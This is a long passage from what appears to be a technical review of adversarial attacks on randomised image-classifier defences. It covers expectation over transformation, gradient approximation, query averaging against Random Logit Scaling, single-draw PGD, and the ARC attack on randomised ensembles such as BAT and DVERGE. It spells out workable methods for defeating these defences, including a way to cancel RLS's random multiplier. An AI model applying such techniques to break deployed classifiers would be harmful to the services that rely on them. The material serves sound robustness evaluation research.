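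Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied EOT to the resizing and padding defence and reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 to 0.0%, compared with 32.8% under the single-step attack reported by Xie and colleagues. Their task was also harder. They used a budget of about 8/255 rather than 10/255, and they made the classifier output a randomly chosen target label for every image. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws.

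For a single image, ten out of ten is modest evidence, because a perturbation that fools only 74% of draws will pass this test about one time in twenty. But the ImageNet tests used 1,000 images with ten draws each, which makes about 10,000 draws without a correct answer. The perturbations must therefore have fooled nearly every pattern. The earlier attack on 21 patterns had put the effective variety of this defence below 3. The EOT result puts it at about 1, which means the 12,528 patterns gave no more protection than a single pattern against an attacker who averages over draws.

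### Random crops, dropped pixels and pruned activations

Guo and colleagues cut 30 random 90-by-90-pixel squares from a 224-by-224 image, enlarged each one to full size and averaged the network's predictions. Against attackers who knew the network but not the defence, this kept 40–60% of predictions correct, compared with an expected maximum of 76% without an attack. They wrote that the randomness of their defences made them difficult for an adversary to get around.

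One crop has 135 × 135 = 18,225 possible positions, so there are about 10¹²⁸ ways to choose 30 in order. This number is a poor measure of how hard the defence is to attack, because averaging over more crops makes the output more predictable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner bypassed the cropping defence by applying EOT directly.

Guo and colleagues' other random defences, which rebuild the picture from half of its pixels or from patches of clean images, needed an extra technique because they have no useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the real transformation when computing the classifier's output. When working backwards to the gradient, they pretended that the transformation had returned its input unchanged:

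∇ₓ f(t_θ(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at t_θ(x)

This works because the rebuilt picture closely resembles the original. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps and draws it still leads to an adversarial example. By combining this method with EOT, the researchers reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences, at the smallest perturbation budget Guo's team had considered, and made the classifier assign their chosen label to every image. They noted that patch-based rebuilding might hold up better against an attacker who lacked full information about the process.

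Pixel dropping shows that the number of possible random choices matters little. The defence independently keeps or drops each of the 150,528 values in the image, which gives more than 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible masks. An attacker can't list them all, but a modest sample is enough to attack the average because the network responds in much the same way to all the rebuilt images.

EOT also works when the randomness is inside the network. Dhillon and colleagues had tested their activation pruning with single-step attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell to 9% with a budget of about 4/255 and to 0% with about 8/255. Accuracy at the larger budget was still below 10% when they counted an image as correct if any of ten draws gave the right label. Some of the perturbations evidently failed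 on a few draws, which did not happen with resizing and padding.

Averaging over m samples multiplies the computation in each attack step by m. A white-box attacker runs the attack on their own computer, so a factor of 10 or 30 is rarely an obstacle. Designers sometimes count the extra computation as a benefit of randomness, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner hold that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Many stochastic defences fail even against PGD without averaging.

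### Averaging answers instead of gradients

A query-only attacker cannot compute gradients, but can submit each image k times and average the scores. The variance of the noise in the average falls in proportion to 1/k, just as it does for averaged gradients. Unlike a gradient sample, however, each repeat requires a query, and the classifier's operator can limit queries, charge for them or watch for suspicious patterns.

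Noise does most damage to attacks that compare the scores of nearly identical images. One such attack, called ZOO, estimates the gradient for each pixel value by raising and lowering it by a tiny amount h:

gᵢ = [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here eᵢ selects the i-th pixel value. If random noise with a standard deviation of σ reaches the loss, the error in gᵢ has a standard deviation of σ/(√2·h). For h = 0.0001, the value used in *Output Randomization*, that is about 7,000 times σ. Reducing the error to σ would take 50 million repeats of every query. In the paper's tests on 100 ImageNet images, adding noise with a variance of just 0.01 to the output probabilities cut the success rate of another gradient-estimating attack from 100% to 2%.

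The same paper found that averaging sometimes helps the attacker. ZOO with its usual optimisation method failed even when it averaged. With a different method, the Newton solver, it succeeded on handwritten digits and small photographs by averaging multiple answers per query. The attackers who averaged had only twice the normal query limit, so one averaging over ten answers would have had a fifth as many steps as one who did not average. This limit may explain their failures as much as the defence does. A white-box attacker overcame the noise by averaging over a small number of samples.

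In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) tested averaging against a newer defence, Random Logit Scaling (RLS), and three earlier ones. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and converts the logits into probabilities. RLS multiplies all the logits by the same random number, drawn afresh for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy on ordinary images does not change, but the probabilities vary greatly. If the top label is twice as probable as the next, a multiplier of 10 makes it 1,024 times as probable, while a multiplier of 0.5 makes it only 1.4 times as probable.

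The researchers used the Square attack, which adds random square patches to an image and keeps those that lower the score of the correct label. Under RLS, a small multiplier can make a useless patch look helpful, and a large one can hide the effect of a useful patch. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 12.75/255. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on every image after an average of 115 queries. The table gives the attack's success rate when the attacker averages k answers for each version of the image.

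| Defence | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLS, multiplier 0.5–10 | 40% | 51% | 55% | 62% | 72% | 74% |
| RLS, multiplier 0.5–1,000 | 36% | 41% | 43% | 76% | 70% | 73% |
| Noise on the input (0.01) | 57% | 77% | 83% | 97% | 93% | 84% |
| Noise on the output | 57% | 66% | 70% | 87% | 89% | 84% |
| Noise on internal features | 59% | 67% | 72% | 85% | 87% | 84% |

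The columns are not perfectly comparable. For k up to 10, the researchers used 2,000 images and allowed 1,000 steps, so a larger k also meant more queries. For larger k, they used 1,000 images and the general limit of 10,000 queries, which allowed 400 steps at k = 25 but only 100 at k = 100. The drop in steps probably explains why success against the three earlier defences peaks at k = 25 or 50 and then falls.

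Attackers roughly doubled their success rate against RLS, from 36–40% to more than 70%, when they used their 10,000 queries to average repeated answers instead of taking extra steps. Much of the apparent robustness of RLS therefore came from how attackers used their queries. Dashtbani and colleagues argue that RLS provides genuine robustness and does not merely delay the attacker, because raising the query limit from 1,000 to 10,000 added only about two to five percentage points to the success rate. But the attackers in that comparison did not average.

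RLS still did better than the earlier defences at every k, and all of them increased the number of queries an attacker needed. At k = 100, successful attacks on RLS took about 2,000 to 2,200 queries on average, nearly twenty times as many as on the undefended network, and attacks failed on more than a quarter of the images. Input noise did worse. At k = 25, attackers succeeded on 97% of the images after about 1,260 queries on average, eleven times the undefended figure. Even a tenfold increase may be useful to a service that charges for queries or blocks heavy users. Dashtbani and colleagues add that the extra queries make an attack easier to detect, but they accept that an attacker who repeats queries enough times could remove the effect of the noise.

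RLS also protects only against attackers who rely on scores. It never changes the predicted label, so the same perturbations fool the classifier under every draw, and its effective variety, as defined earlier, is 1 wherever an adversarial example exists. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that it has little effect on attackers who look only at the label, though such attacks usually need many more queries. A white-box attacker can ignore the multiplier and attack the original network.

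Even an attacker who relies on scores may not need to average. RLS multiplies every logit by the same random number in each query, so the number cancels out of any ratio of logits or their differences. An attacker who sees the scaled logits, as in the researchers' threat model, can subtract the highest incorrect logit from the correct one and divide the result by the gap between the highest and lowest logits. This ratio is the same for every multiplier and reaches zero exactly when the correct logit equals the highest incorrect one. A single query therefore gives a noise-free measure of progress, whether the multiplier ranges up to 10 or up to 1,000.

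## Ordinary attacks that succeed without averaging

To test whether an attacker has to average over draws to defeat a stochastic defence, Gao and colleagues repeated earlier attacks with one draw per step. Most of the attacks still succeeded on nearly every image, as long as the attacker took enough steps of a suitable size. EOT's success had led many researchers to assume that averaging was necessary. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had written that the gradient from a single draw is ineffective against a randomised network.

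### Random rotation at equal cost

Gao and colleagues first tested random rotation by up to 90 degrees in either direction. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and allowed each attack 50 gradients per image. One attack took 10 steps with five draws per step, and the other took 50 steps with one draw per step.

| Attacker's aim | PGD-10 with EOT-5 | PGD-50 with EOT-1 |
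|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 100% | 100% |
| A chosen label | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The test shows that a random angle from a 180-degree range fails to stop an attack designed for fixed networks. Averaging made no difference to the success rate, but both attacks came too close to 100% for the test to show which one uses its gradients better.

The comparison measures computation as the number of steps times the number of draws per step. This is fair if the attacker's hardware is fully occupied. But as Gao and colleagues note in their appendix, an attacker with spare memory can compute all the gradients for one step at the same time, whereas the steps themselves must run in sequence. On such a machine, PGD-10 with EOT-5 could finish in about a fifth of the time PGD-50 takes.

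### Five earlier attacks repeated with one draw per step

Gao and colleagues then took the published code for attacks on five defences and set the number of draws per step to one. Three of the defences were the random crops of Guo and colleagues, the resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues, and the activation pruning of Dhillon and colleagues. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposed the fourth, a network designed to have no usable gradient. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed the fifth, a detector that uses random noise to recognise manipulated inputs.

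| Defence | Earlier attack: steps × draws | Gradients | Success | One draw per step: gradients | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 1,000 × 30 | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detector | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

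Against resizing and padding, the attack needed 200 gradients, whereas the earlier EOT attack used 30,000. The earlier attackers were not trying to minimise the number of gradients, so the 150-fold difference does not show how many of them were unnecessary. They also aimed for a randomly chosen label on each ImageNet image, whereas Gao and colleagues describe their own runs as untargeted, so some of the difference may come from an easier goal.

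The **activation pruning** defence keeps large activations more often than small ones, so the strongest survive nearly every run and the runs have much in common. In one of their main settings, Dhillon and colleagues sampled with replacement as many times as the layer has activations. In a wide layer, an activation of average size then survives about 63% of the time, one five times as large survives more than 99% of the time, and one a tenth as large survives about 10% of the time.

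The 100% success rate for this defence is doubtful, however. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reported that the attackers' 2018 copy of the defence contained a flaw that weakened it, and that the attack was not effective against a correct version. Gao and colleagues ran the 2018 attackers' code with matching settings, so their result probably applies to the weakened version. Dhillon and Carlini did reduce the correct version's accuracy to 0.1%, but only by replacing the gradient with an approximation. The defence still fails, but there is no good evidence that a plain attack defeats it.

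The k-winners-take-all network of Xiao and colleagues is deterministic. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, making the result jump. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even small input changes almost always alter the selection. They knew that attackers could average out random gradients, so they wanted a network with an undefined gradient instead.

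*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that when the attackers ran plain PGD against the defence for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and they seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. The loss stayed flat and then jumped as the input changed by less than a thousandth, so each gradient was valid only in a tiny region. The attackers therefore added random noise to the image up to 20,000 times per step to estimate the average slope of the loss over a wider neighbourhood. This reduced accuracy to 0% for an ordinary network and 0.16% for an adversarially trained one, compared with the 13.1% and 50.0% that Xiao and colleagues had reported.

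In this case, the attacker adds the randomness. Gao and colleagues included the defence because the earlier attack relied heavily on averaging. They kept the attacker's noise but used one noisy estimate per step, and took 40,000 steps of 0.1/255. The earlier attack nominally used 100,000 gradients, but it took 100 estimates per step at first, 1,000 from the 20th step and 20,000 from the 40th, for a total of more than 1.2 million if all 100 steps ran.

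The detector of Roth and colleagues adds random noise to the input many times and measures the average change in the gaps between the logits. An attacker has to fool both this detector and the classifier. For an ordinary image, the gaps tend not to move in any particular direction. For a typical adversarial image, the noise partly undoes the perturbation, and the logits shift back towards the correct label. Roth and colleagues reported that the detector caught 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary images. The detection rate was almost the same for attacks with 10 steps and with 1,000.

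More steps did not help because PGD was optimising the wrong objective. It maximises the loss, which makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong label, and the detector picks this up. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* instead altered images so that their logits matched those of a real image from another class. The altered images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them with one type of noise and 10% with ten types. When the attack also used EOT to make the altered images stable under noise, the detector caught none.

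Gao and colleagues kept this new goal and removed only the averaging, so their attack on the detector was "ordinary" only in that respect. It used 4,000 gradients, as many as the earlier attack, with one per step, and succeeded on 96.1% of the images. They did not tune the step size further, which may partly explain why the rate was below 100%.

Only three of the five defences are stochastic classifiers, and one of those three results is in doubt. The evidence that plain PGD defeats stochastic classifiers therefore comes mainly from random crops, resizing and padding, and rotation. Attackers had already broken all five defences with EOT, so the sample leaves out defences that might have held up better. Gao and colleagues draw their conclusions about defences that transform the input, though they expect similar results for other kinds.

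### How small steps average over draws

Each gradient comes from a new draw, so an attack that uses one draw per step accumulates the effects of 1,000 draws in its perturbation over 1,000 steps. Gao and colleagues describe this as an implicit expectation across the attack's iterations.

Consider a single pixel value that the attacker should raise. Suppose that the gradient under a random draw has the correct sign with probability p, and that p stays the same throughout the attack. After n steps of size α, and ignoring the budget for now, the value has moved in the right direction by an average of

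n · α · (2p − 1)

with a standard deviation of

2α · √( n · p · (1 − p) )

If p = 0.6, about 600 of 1,000 steps go in the right direction and 400 in the wrong one. With steps of 0.1/255 and no budget, the value would drift by 20/255 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3/255. The budget limits the change to 8/255, which the value reaches after about 400 steps. It then stays close to that limit, on average about 0.2/255 below it in the long run, because right steps soon reverse the wrong ones. The attacker ends up with nearly the same perturbation as if every sign had been correct.

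An attacker who takes only one step gets no such benefit. If 60% of the signs are correct, a single step of 8/255 moves the pixel values an average of only 1.6/255 in the right direction. Against a roughly linear network, that is about as effective as a step of 1.6/255 with every sign correct. The claim that a gradient from a single draw is ineffective is therefore more reasonable for single-step attacks than for multi-step attacks.

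Random crops show the same effect. In the version that Gao and colleagues attacked, each crop is a 90-pixel square from a 299-pixel image, covering 9% of the picture. The gradient is zero outside the crop, but a pixel near the centre falls inside about 18% of the crops, so it receives roughly 180 updates over 1,000 steps. Gao and colleagues used a step size 100 times smaller than the earlier attack's, and the combined updates fooled a classifier that used 30 crops for each decision.

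### Why the steps have to shrink

Taking more steps does not help if each step is too large. With p = 0.6 and steps of 2/255, four wrong steps in a row take a pixel value from the limit back to zero. In the long run the value is about 3.5/255 below the limit on average, however many steps the attacker takes. When the average gap is small compared with the budget, it is approximately

α · (1 − p) / (2p − 1)

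The denominator shrinks as p approaches one half, so the attacker needs smaller steps to keep the gap the same. Covering the same distance then takes more steps, because each step is smaller and a smaller share of them go in the right direction. The table shows the step size that keeps the average gap at 1/255 and the average number of steps of that size needed to reach the limit of 8/255.

| Chance that one gradient has the correct sign | Step size | Steps needed |
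|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5/255 | 80 |
| 55% | 0.22/255 | 360 |
| 51% | 0.04/255 | 9,800 |
| 50.1% | 0.004/255 | about 1,000,000 |

Each time the margin above 50% shrinks tenfold, the attack needs about 100 times as many steps. An attack with 100 steps can therefore fail completely against a defence that 10,000 smaller steps would break. Steps can be smaller than 1/255 because the attacker's computer stores fractions of a pixel level, and the attacker only has to round the finished image.

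The chance of a correct sign depends on how much the gradient varies between draws compared with its average. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* reports that the variance of the input gradient correlates strongly with how well stochastic defences perform in tests. This correlation fits the calculation, but it also means a defence can do well in a test simply because the attack took too few steps to overcome the noise.

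Averaging within each step has almost the same effect as taking more steps. If one gradient has the correct sign 60% of the time and the noise is roughly normal, the average of ten gradients has the correct sign about 79% of the time. One step with this average moves the pixel value by 0.58α in the right direction on average, while ten steps with one gradient each move it by 2α. To match this, the attacker who averages has to take steps about 3.5 times as large. The random spread of the two attacks is then the same to within about 10%.

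Gao and colleagues plotted accuracy against the total number of gradients for attacks on k-winners-take-all. The curve for a plain attack with small steps almost coincided with the curve for an averaging attack with larger steps. In their tests of Gaussian noise, plain PGD also did better with small steps, while EOT needed larger ones. They suggest that averaging gives the attacker a more reliable gradient, which makes a larger step safe.

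Two of the five results need a different explanation. In the attack on resizing and padding, Gao and colleagues kept the earlier step size of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5/255. The budget allows each pixel value to move by at most 16/255 from one limit to the other. If the attack used the standard sign rule, every step therefore pushed each value to a limit and erased the effect of earlier steps. The finished perturbation would contain the signs of a single gradient, computed under one random pattern, and would still fool the network under other patterns. In that case, the many steps did little averaging, and the attack succeeded because the patterns were so similar.

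The attack on activation pruning used Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of past gradients. With Adam's usual settings, this average mainly reflects about the last ten gradients, close to the ten draws per step in the earlier attack. Setting the number of draws to one therefore removed the averaging within each step, but Adam still averaged gradients across steps.

Extra steps, like EOT, only remove noise from the gradient, so neither can help if no perturbation within the budget works on most draws.

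### When averaging within each step helps

To find out when EOT improves an attack, Gao and colleagues attacked two defences that add noise to the image, using different combinations of steps and draws. They used ImageNet and a budget of 8/255, and classified each image by majority vote over 500 draws. For each combination, they reported the best result among several step sizes.

The first defence was noise injection, one of the transformations in Raff and colleagues' barrage. It randomly picks a type of noise, such as Gaussian noise or scattered black and white pixels, and then its strength. When attacks aimed for a chosen label, both PGD-100 with one draw per step and PGD-10 with EOT-10 succeeded almost 100% of the time. Choosing among several types of noise adds many possible outcomes, but did not make the gradients noisy enough for averaging to matter.

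The second defence was randomised smoothing, whose strength depends on the standard deviation of its Gaussian noise, σ, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At σ = 0.25, plain PGD performed well if it ran for more steps. EOT began to help significantly at σ = 0.5, which is 127.5/255, or about 16 times the attacker's budget. The table compares two attacks at σ = 0.5 that each used 1,000 gradients and aimed at a chosen label.

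| Attack on smoothing with σ = 0.5 | Success |
|---|---|
| PGD-1,000 with EOT-1 | 34.8% |
| PGD-100 with EOT-10 | 40.3% |

With about 1,000 test images, each success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The simple calculation for a single pixel value predicts almost no difference for the same amount of computation, but it assumes that the best direction stays the same throughout the attack and that the attacker can choose any step size. The smallest step that Gao and colleagues tried was 0.5/255, five times as large as the steps they used against k-winners-take-all. Smaller steps might have narrowed the gap, although an attacker limited to 1,000 steps could not have made them arbitrarily small.

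Both attacks produced the chosen label on fewer than half of the images. It is unclear from these results whether the other images had no suitable perturbation within the budget or whether a longer attack would have found one. The networks were also trained on images with the same noise, which affects their robustness separately from the random draws. Their accuracy without an attack was 57% at σ = 0.5 and 67% at σ = 0.25, compared with about 76% for the undefended network.

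Gao and colleagues state that their results do not invalidate EOT as a way to build stronger attacks, and they found it more helpful for targeted attacks, where precise gradients seem to matter more. They advise tuning the number of steps and the step size of an ordinary attack first, and adding EOT only afterwards. If researchers report only that EOT broke a defence, readers may wrongly conclude that the defence would stop an attacker who did not use it. A successful attack without averaging shows that the random draws provided even less protection than such a report implies.

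Tests of new defences still tend to use far fewer steps than the attacks on k-winners-take-all and the noise-based detector. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), for example, evaluates a new stochastic defence on CIFAR-10 with attacks that include PGD with up to 100 steps, five draws per step and five restarts. Robust accuracy fell from 79.8% after 10 steps to 76.5% after 50 and 76.1% after 100. The paper interprets the continued decline as a sign that the gradients are informative. But accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points over the last 50 steps, and an attack can level off like this when its steps are too large for the noise in the gradient, even if better perturbations exist. A run with several thousand smaller steps would help show whether they do.

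## Choosing at random among a few trained classifiers

Averaging over draws worked well against random crops and padding because the draws were so similar. The members of a randomised ensemble can differ far more, since a designer can train them to err in different ways. An ensemble usually has only a few members, so an attacker can compute the average gradient exactly instead of estimating it from a sample. Averaged PGD therefore seemed a thorough test of these ensembles, but it greatly overstated their robust accuracy, in one case by 28 percentage points.

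### The game-theoretic argument

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that no fixed classifier can be the best defence against every attack. They studied problems with two labels as a game between a defender, who picks a classifier, and an attacker, who then alters the inputs. The best attack takes inputs close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, and moves them just across it. A strip beside the boundary then no longer contains inputs of the class that the classifier predicts there, so the defender does better by switching the label inside the strip. The switch creates a new boundary and therefore a new best attack, so neither side can settle on a fixed strategy.

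A defender can also switch the label only some of the time. In one of their examples, an attacker can turn eight inputs into errors. Moving the boundary permanently prevents five of these attacks but allows four new ones, for a total of seven. An even mixture of the old classifier and a switched one leaves two attacks that always work and six that work half the time, and adds three new ones that work half the time. The expected number of errors is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

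Their theorem assumes that the attacker does not randomise, and that it gains 1 for each error it causes and loses λ for each input it alters. The risk is the error rate minus λ times the fraction of inputs altered. For any fixed classifier h₁, let h₂ be the defender's best response to the optimal attack on h₁. A defence that uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise has a strictly lower risk than h₁ alone whenever α is less than 1 but greater than both λ and 1 − λ.

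Pinot and colleagues justified the penalty λ for altering inputs by pointing out that real attackers have limited resources and may want to avoid detection. However, the penalty also limits the improvement the theorem guarantees. In the proof, the improvement equals 1 − α times the share of the data that belongs to one of the two classes and lies within the attacker's budget of the boundary. Since α must exceed 1 − λ, the improvement is always smaller than λ. With a penalty of 0.05, the defence has to use h₁ more than 95% of the time and gains less than five percentage points. The usual robustness test has no penalty, so no value of α satisfies the condition, and mixing may help or harm depending on the data. The theorem does not conflict with the later proof by Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues that some fixed rule always matches a random choice between two-class classifiers, because their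 attacker alters inputs without penalty.

### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues derived a practical method, boosted adversarial training (BAT), from this theory. They trained a first network adversarially, made adversarial examples against it, and then trained a second network on those examples in the ordinary way. For each input, the defence used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

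On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 under averaged PGD, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, the mixture had 0.40 and the single network 0.26. The appendix gives the accuracy of the mixture's first network under attack on CIFAR-10 as 0.46, so mixing added 0.09 of the 0.13 gain and the choice of first network accounted for the rest.

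The test was careful by the standards of the time. The attack ran for 100 steps from three random starting points and used the exact probabilities of the two networks. Doubling the steps made no difference. Accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew, which researchers often take as evidence that an attack's gradients are sound.

### How averaging can miss an easy attack

For example, a defence might choose with equal probability between two linear classifiers whose boundaries are perpendicular and both lie at distance 1 from the input. The attacker may move the input by a straight-line distance of up to 1.2. Each classifier's gradient points straight at its own boundary, so the average gradient points halfway between the two. A move of 1.2 in that direction brings the input only 1.2/√2 ≈ 0.85 closer to each boundary and crosses neither. A move of 1.2 straight at one boundary crosses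 it and fools that classifier, so the attack succeeds half the time.

| Move of length 1.2 | Progress towards boundary 1 | Progress towards boundary 2 | Draws fooled | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at boundary 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| Averaged direction | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0% | 0.62 |

The last column uses the standard logistic loss and assumes that each classifier's output changes by 1 per unit of distance. The useless move has the higher average loss. Extra steps and restarts cannot fix the attack because it is already maximising this loss, which differs from the error rate.

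If the budget exceeds √2 ≈ 1.41, a step in the averaged direction crosses both boundaries and is the best possible attack. Averaging therefore fails only for budgets between 1 and 1.41, and a test that raises the budget until accuracy reaches zero will not reveal this failure. With M mutually perpendicular boundaries, averaging fails for budgets between 1 and √M.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved a general version for linear classifiers. Each step of averaged PGD is identical to a step of ordinary PGD against a single blended classifier, which need not belong to the ensemble. In the blend, member i has weight αᵢλᵢ, where αᵢ is the probability that the defence picks that member and λᵢ is the probability that the member currently gives to the wrong label. Since λᵢ is close to 1 for members the attack has already fooled and near 0 for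 those still confident in the correct label, averaged PGD can keep pushing against members it has already fooled.

Gradients can also cancel. If two equally likely linear classifiers have exactly opposite weights, an attack that starts midway between their boundaries has an average gradient of zero and never moves, even when it could reach either boundary. BAT creates a similar conflict because it trains its second network to correctly label images perturbed to fool the first, so the two networks' gradients tend to point in different directions.

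### Attacking the members one at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC (short for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers") that avoids the average. For linear classifiers, it goes through the members once, from the most to the least probable:

1. Find the direction that leads straight to the member's boundary.
2. Add enough of this direction to the current perturbation to fool the member, if its boundary is within reach, and rescale the result to the full budget.
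3. Compute the ensemble's expected accuracy under the new perturbation.
4. Keep the new perturbation if this accuracy has not risen, and otherwise return to the old one.

In the perpendicular example, ARC first moves straight toward one classifier's boundary and fools that classifier, which is drawn half the time. When it then attacks the second classifier, the new perturbation fools that one instead of the first, so the success rate stays at 50%, the best possible with this budget.

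For neural networks, ARC repeats the procedure over many small steps. At each step it approximates every network as linear around the current image and estimates which wrong label has the nearest boundary. This search is slow when there are many classes, so Dbouk and Shanbhag considered only a few candidate labels for each image. On CIFAR-100, using four candidates made the attack about 14 times faster without weakening it.

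Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that for two-class linear classifiers that all label the input correctly, ARC always finds a perturbation that fools at least one member if any exists. Averaged PGD has no such guarantee. But ARC may not find the best perturbation. With a budget of 1.5 in the example, a step in the averaged direction moves the input 1.06 towards each boundary and fools both classifiers. The single-pass version of ARC moves it 0.66 towards the first boundary and 1.35 towards the second, and fools only one. Neither attack is always stronger, so a tester can run both and keep the more damaging result for each image.

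### The gains disappear

Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt BAT with five types of network. They chose the mixing probabilities that looked best under averaged PGD, and so used the first network about 90% of the time. The 90%–10% split often associated with BAT comes from this reproduction, whereas Pinot and colleagues reported results for 80%–20%. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

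| Network | Single adversarially trained network, PGD | BAT mixture, averaged PGD | BAT mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

For ResNet-20, the mixture's 15-point gain in accuracy under averaged PGD became a 5-point loss under ARC. Part of that loss comes from comparing results under different attacks. When ARC is used on both, the single ResNet-20 has 42.4% accuracy and the mixture is about 1.7 points worse. Under ARC, the defender's best policy was always to use the first network.

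Averaged PGD was no stronger with ten random restarts. It left the ResNet-20 mixture with 63.0% accuracy, compared with 61.1% without restarts. The restarts select the perturbation with the highest average loss, which may fool the randomly drawn classifier less often than one with a lower average loss. When the defence used the first network at least 80% of the time, attacking only that network reduced accuracy more than averaged PGD did.

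A short calculation would have ruled out the 61.1% robust accuracy without any new attack. The first ResNet-20 fails on at least 54% of images, and the defence uses it about 90% of the time. An attacker who ignores the second network therefore succeeds at least 0.9 × 0.54 ≈ 49% of the time, which limits the mixture's robust accuracy to about 51%. The second network fails on every image when the attacker targets it, so the attacker can also succeed 10% of the time on the images where the first network withstands the attack. This lowers the limit to 46.5%, less than one point above the first network's robust accuracy on its own.

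The simple version of this check is inconclusive for the original experiment. The first network failed on 54% of images and was chosen with probability 0.8, so accuracy under attack could be at most 57%, just above the reported 55%. If the second network was as fragile as the one in the reproduction, the limit falls to about 48%, and the reported figure is impossible. Pinot and colleagues did not report the second network's robustness, but their ordinarily trained network had an accuracy of 0.00 under the same attack.

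The risk bounds for randomised ensembles lead to the same conclusion for all five networks in the table. Because the second member always fails under attack, the bounds limit the mixture's robust accuracy to less than 52%, but averaged PGD gave 57.8% to 63.9%.

### Networks trained to disagree

BAT's second network was fragile by design, so BAT's failure might be weak evidence about more balanced mixtures. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three ResNet-20s trained with DVERGE, a method that encourages networks to rely on different fragile features of an image. Each network resisted about 87% of the perturbations made for the others but none of those made for itself. The defence picked each network a third of the time.

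This mixture had a robust accuracy of 43.4% under averaged PGD, close to that of a single adversarially trained network, but only 14.9% under ARC. A ceiling calculation would not have shown that 43.4% was too high, because three classifiers that always fail on their own could in theory reach 67% together.

The low transfer between the networks was misleading too. A perturbation aimed at one network fools that network, and fools each of the other two about 13% of the time, which suggests a success rate of about 42%. ARC succeeded 85% of the time. On a single image, a perturbation can fool none, one, two or all three of the networks, so its success rate there is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. An average of 85% therefore means that on at least 55% of the images, one perturbation fooled all three. Attacks on one network at a time rarely found these shared perturbations, so measuring how well such attacks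 transfer can make an ensemble look much more diverse than it is.

The gap between the two attacks is much smaller when the networks are alike. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained eight ResNet-20s that differed only in their random starting weights, and limited the straight-line distance the attacker could move an input. ARC was only slightly stronger than averaged PGD. Under both attacks, robust accuracy rose slowly with the number of networks, and all eight together gained less than three percentage points over one.

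### What mixing gains under a stronger attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper proposed a training method called BARRE that uses the risk formulas for random mixtures. The first network is trained with ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on perturbations designed to defeat the whole current mixture, including the new network. BAT left its new network out of the attack, so that network never learned to resist perturbations aimed at it. BARRE also recalculates the probabilities during training, so that a weak member gets a lower probability or zero.

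The table gives accuracy for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using the ARC attack with a budget of 8/255. The third row is for a classifier that picks one MRBoost network at random, although MRBoost is a method for ensembles that combine all their members' outputs.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| Five trained independently | 73.9% | 45.8% |
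| Five trained with MRBoost | 75.9% | 46.7% |
| Five trained with BARRE | 76.3% | 47.35% |

BARRE's robust accuracy was 5.4 points higher than the single network's 41.99%. Five networks trained independently, with no special effort to make them differ, achieved about 70% of that gain. For MobileNetV1 and ResNet-18, BARRE's advantage over independent training was less than one point.

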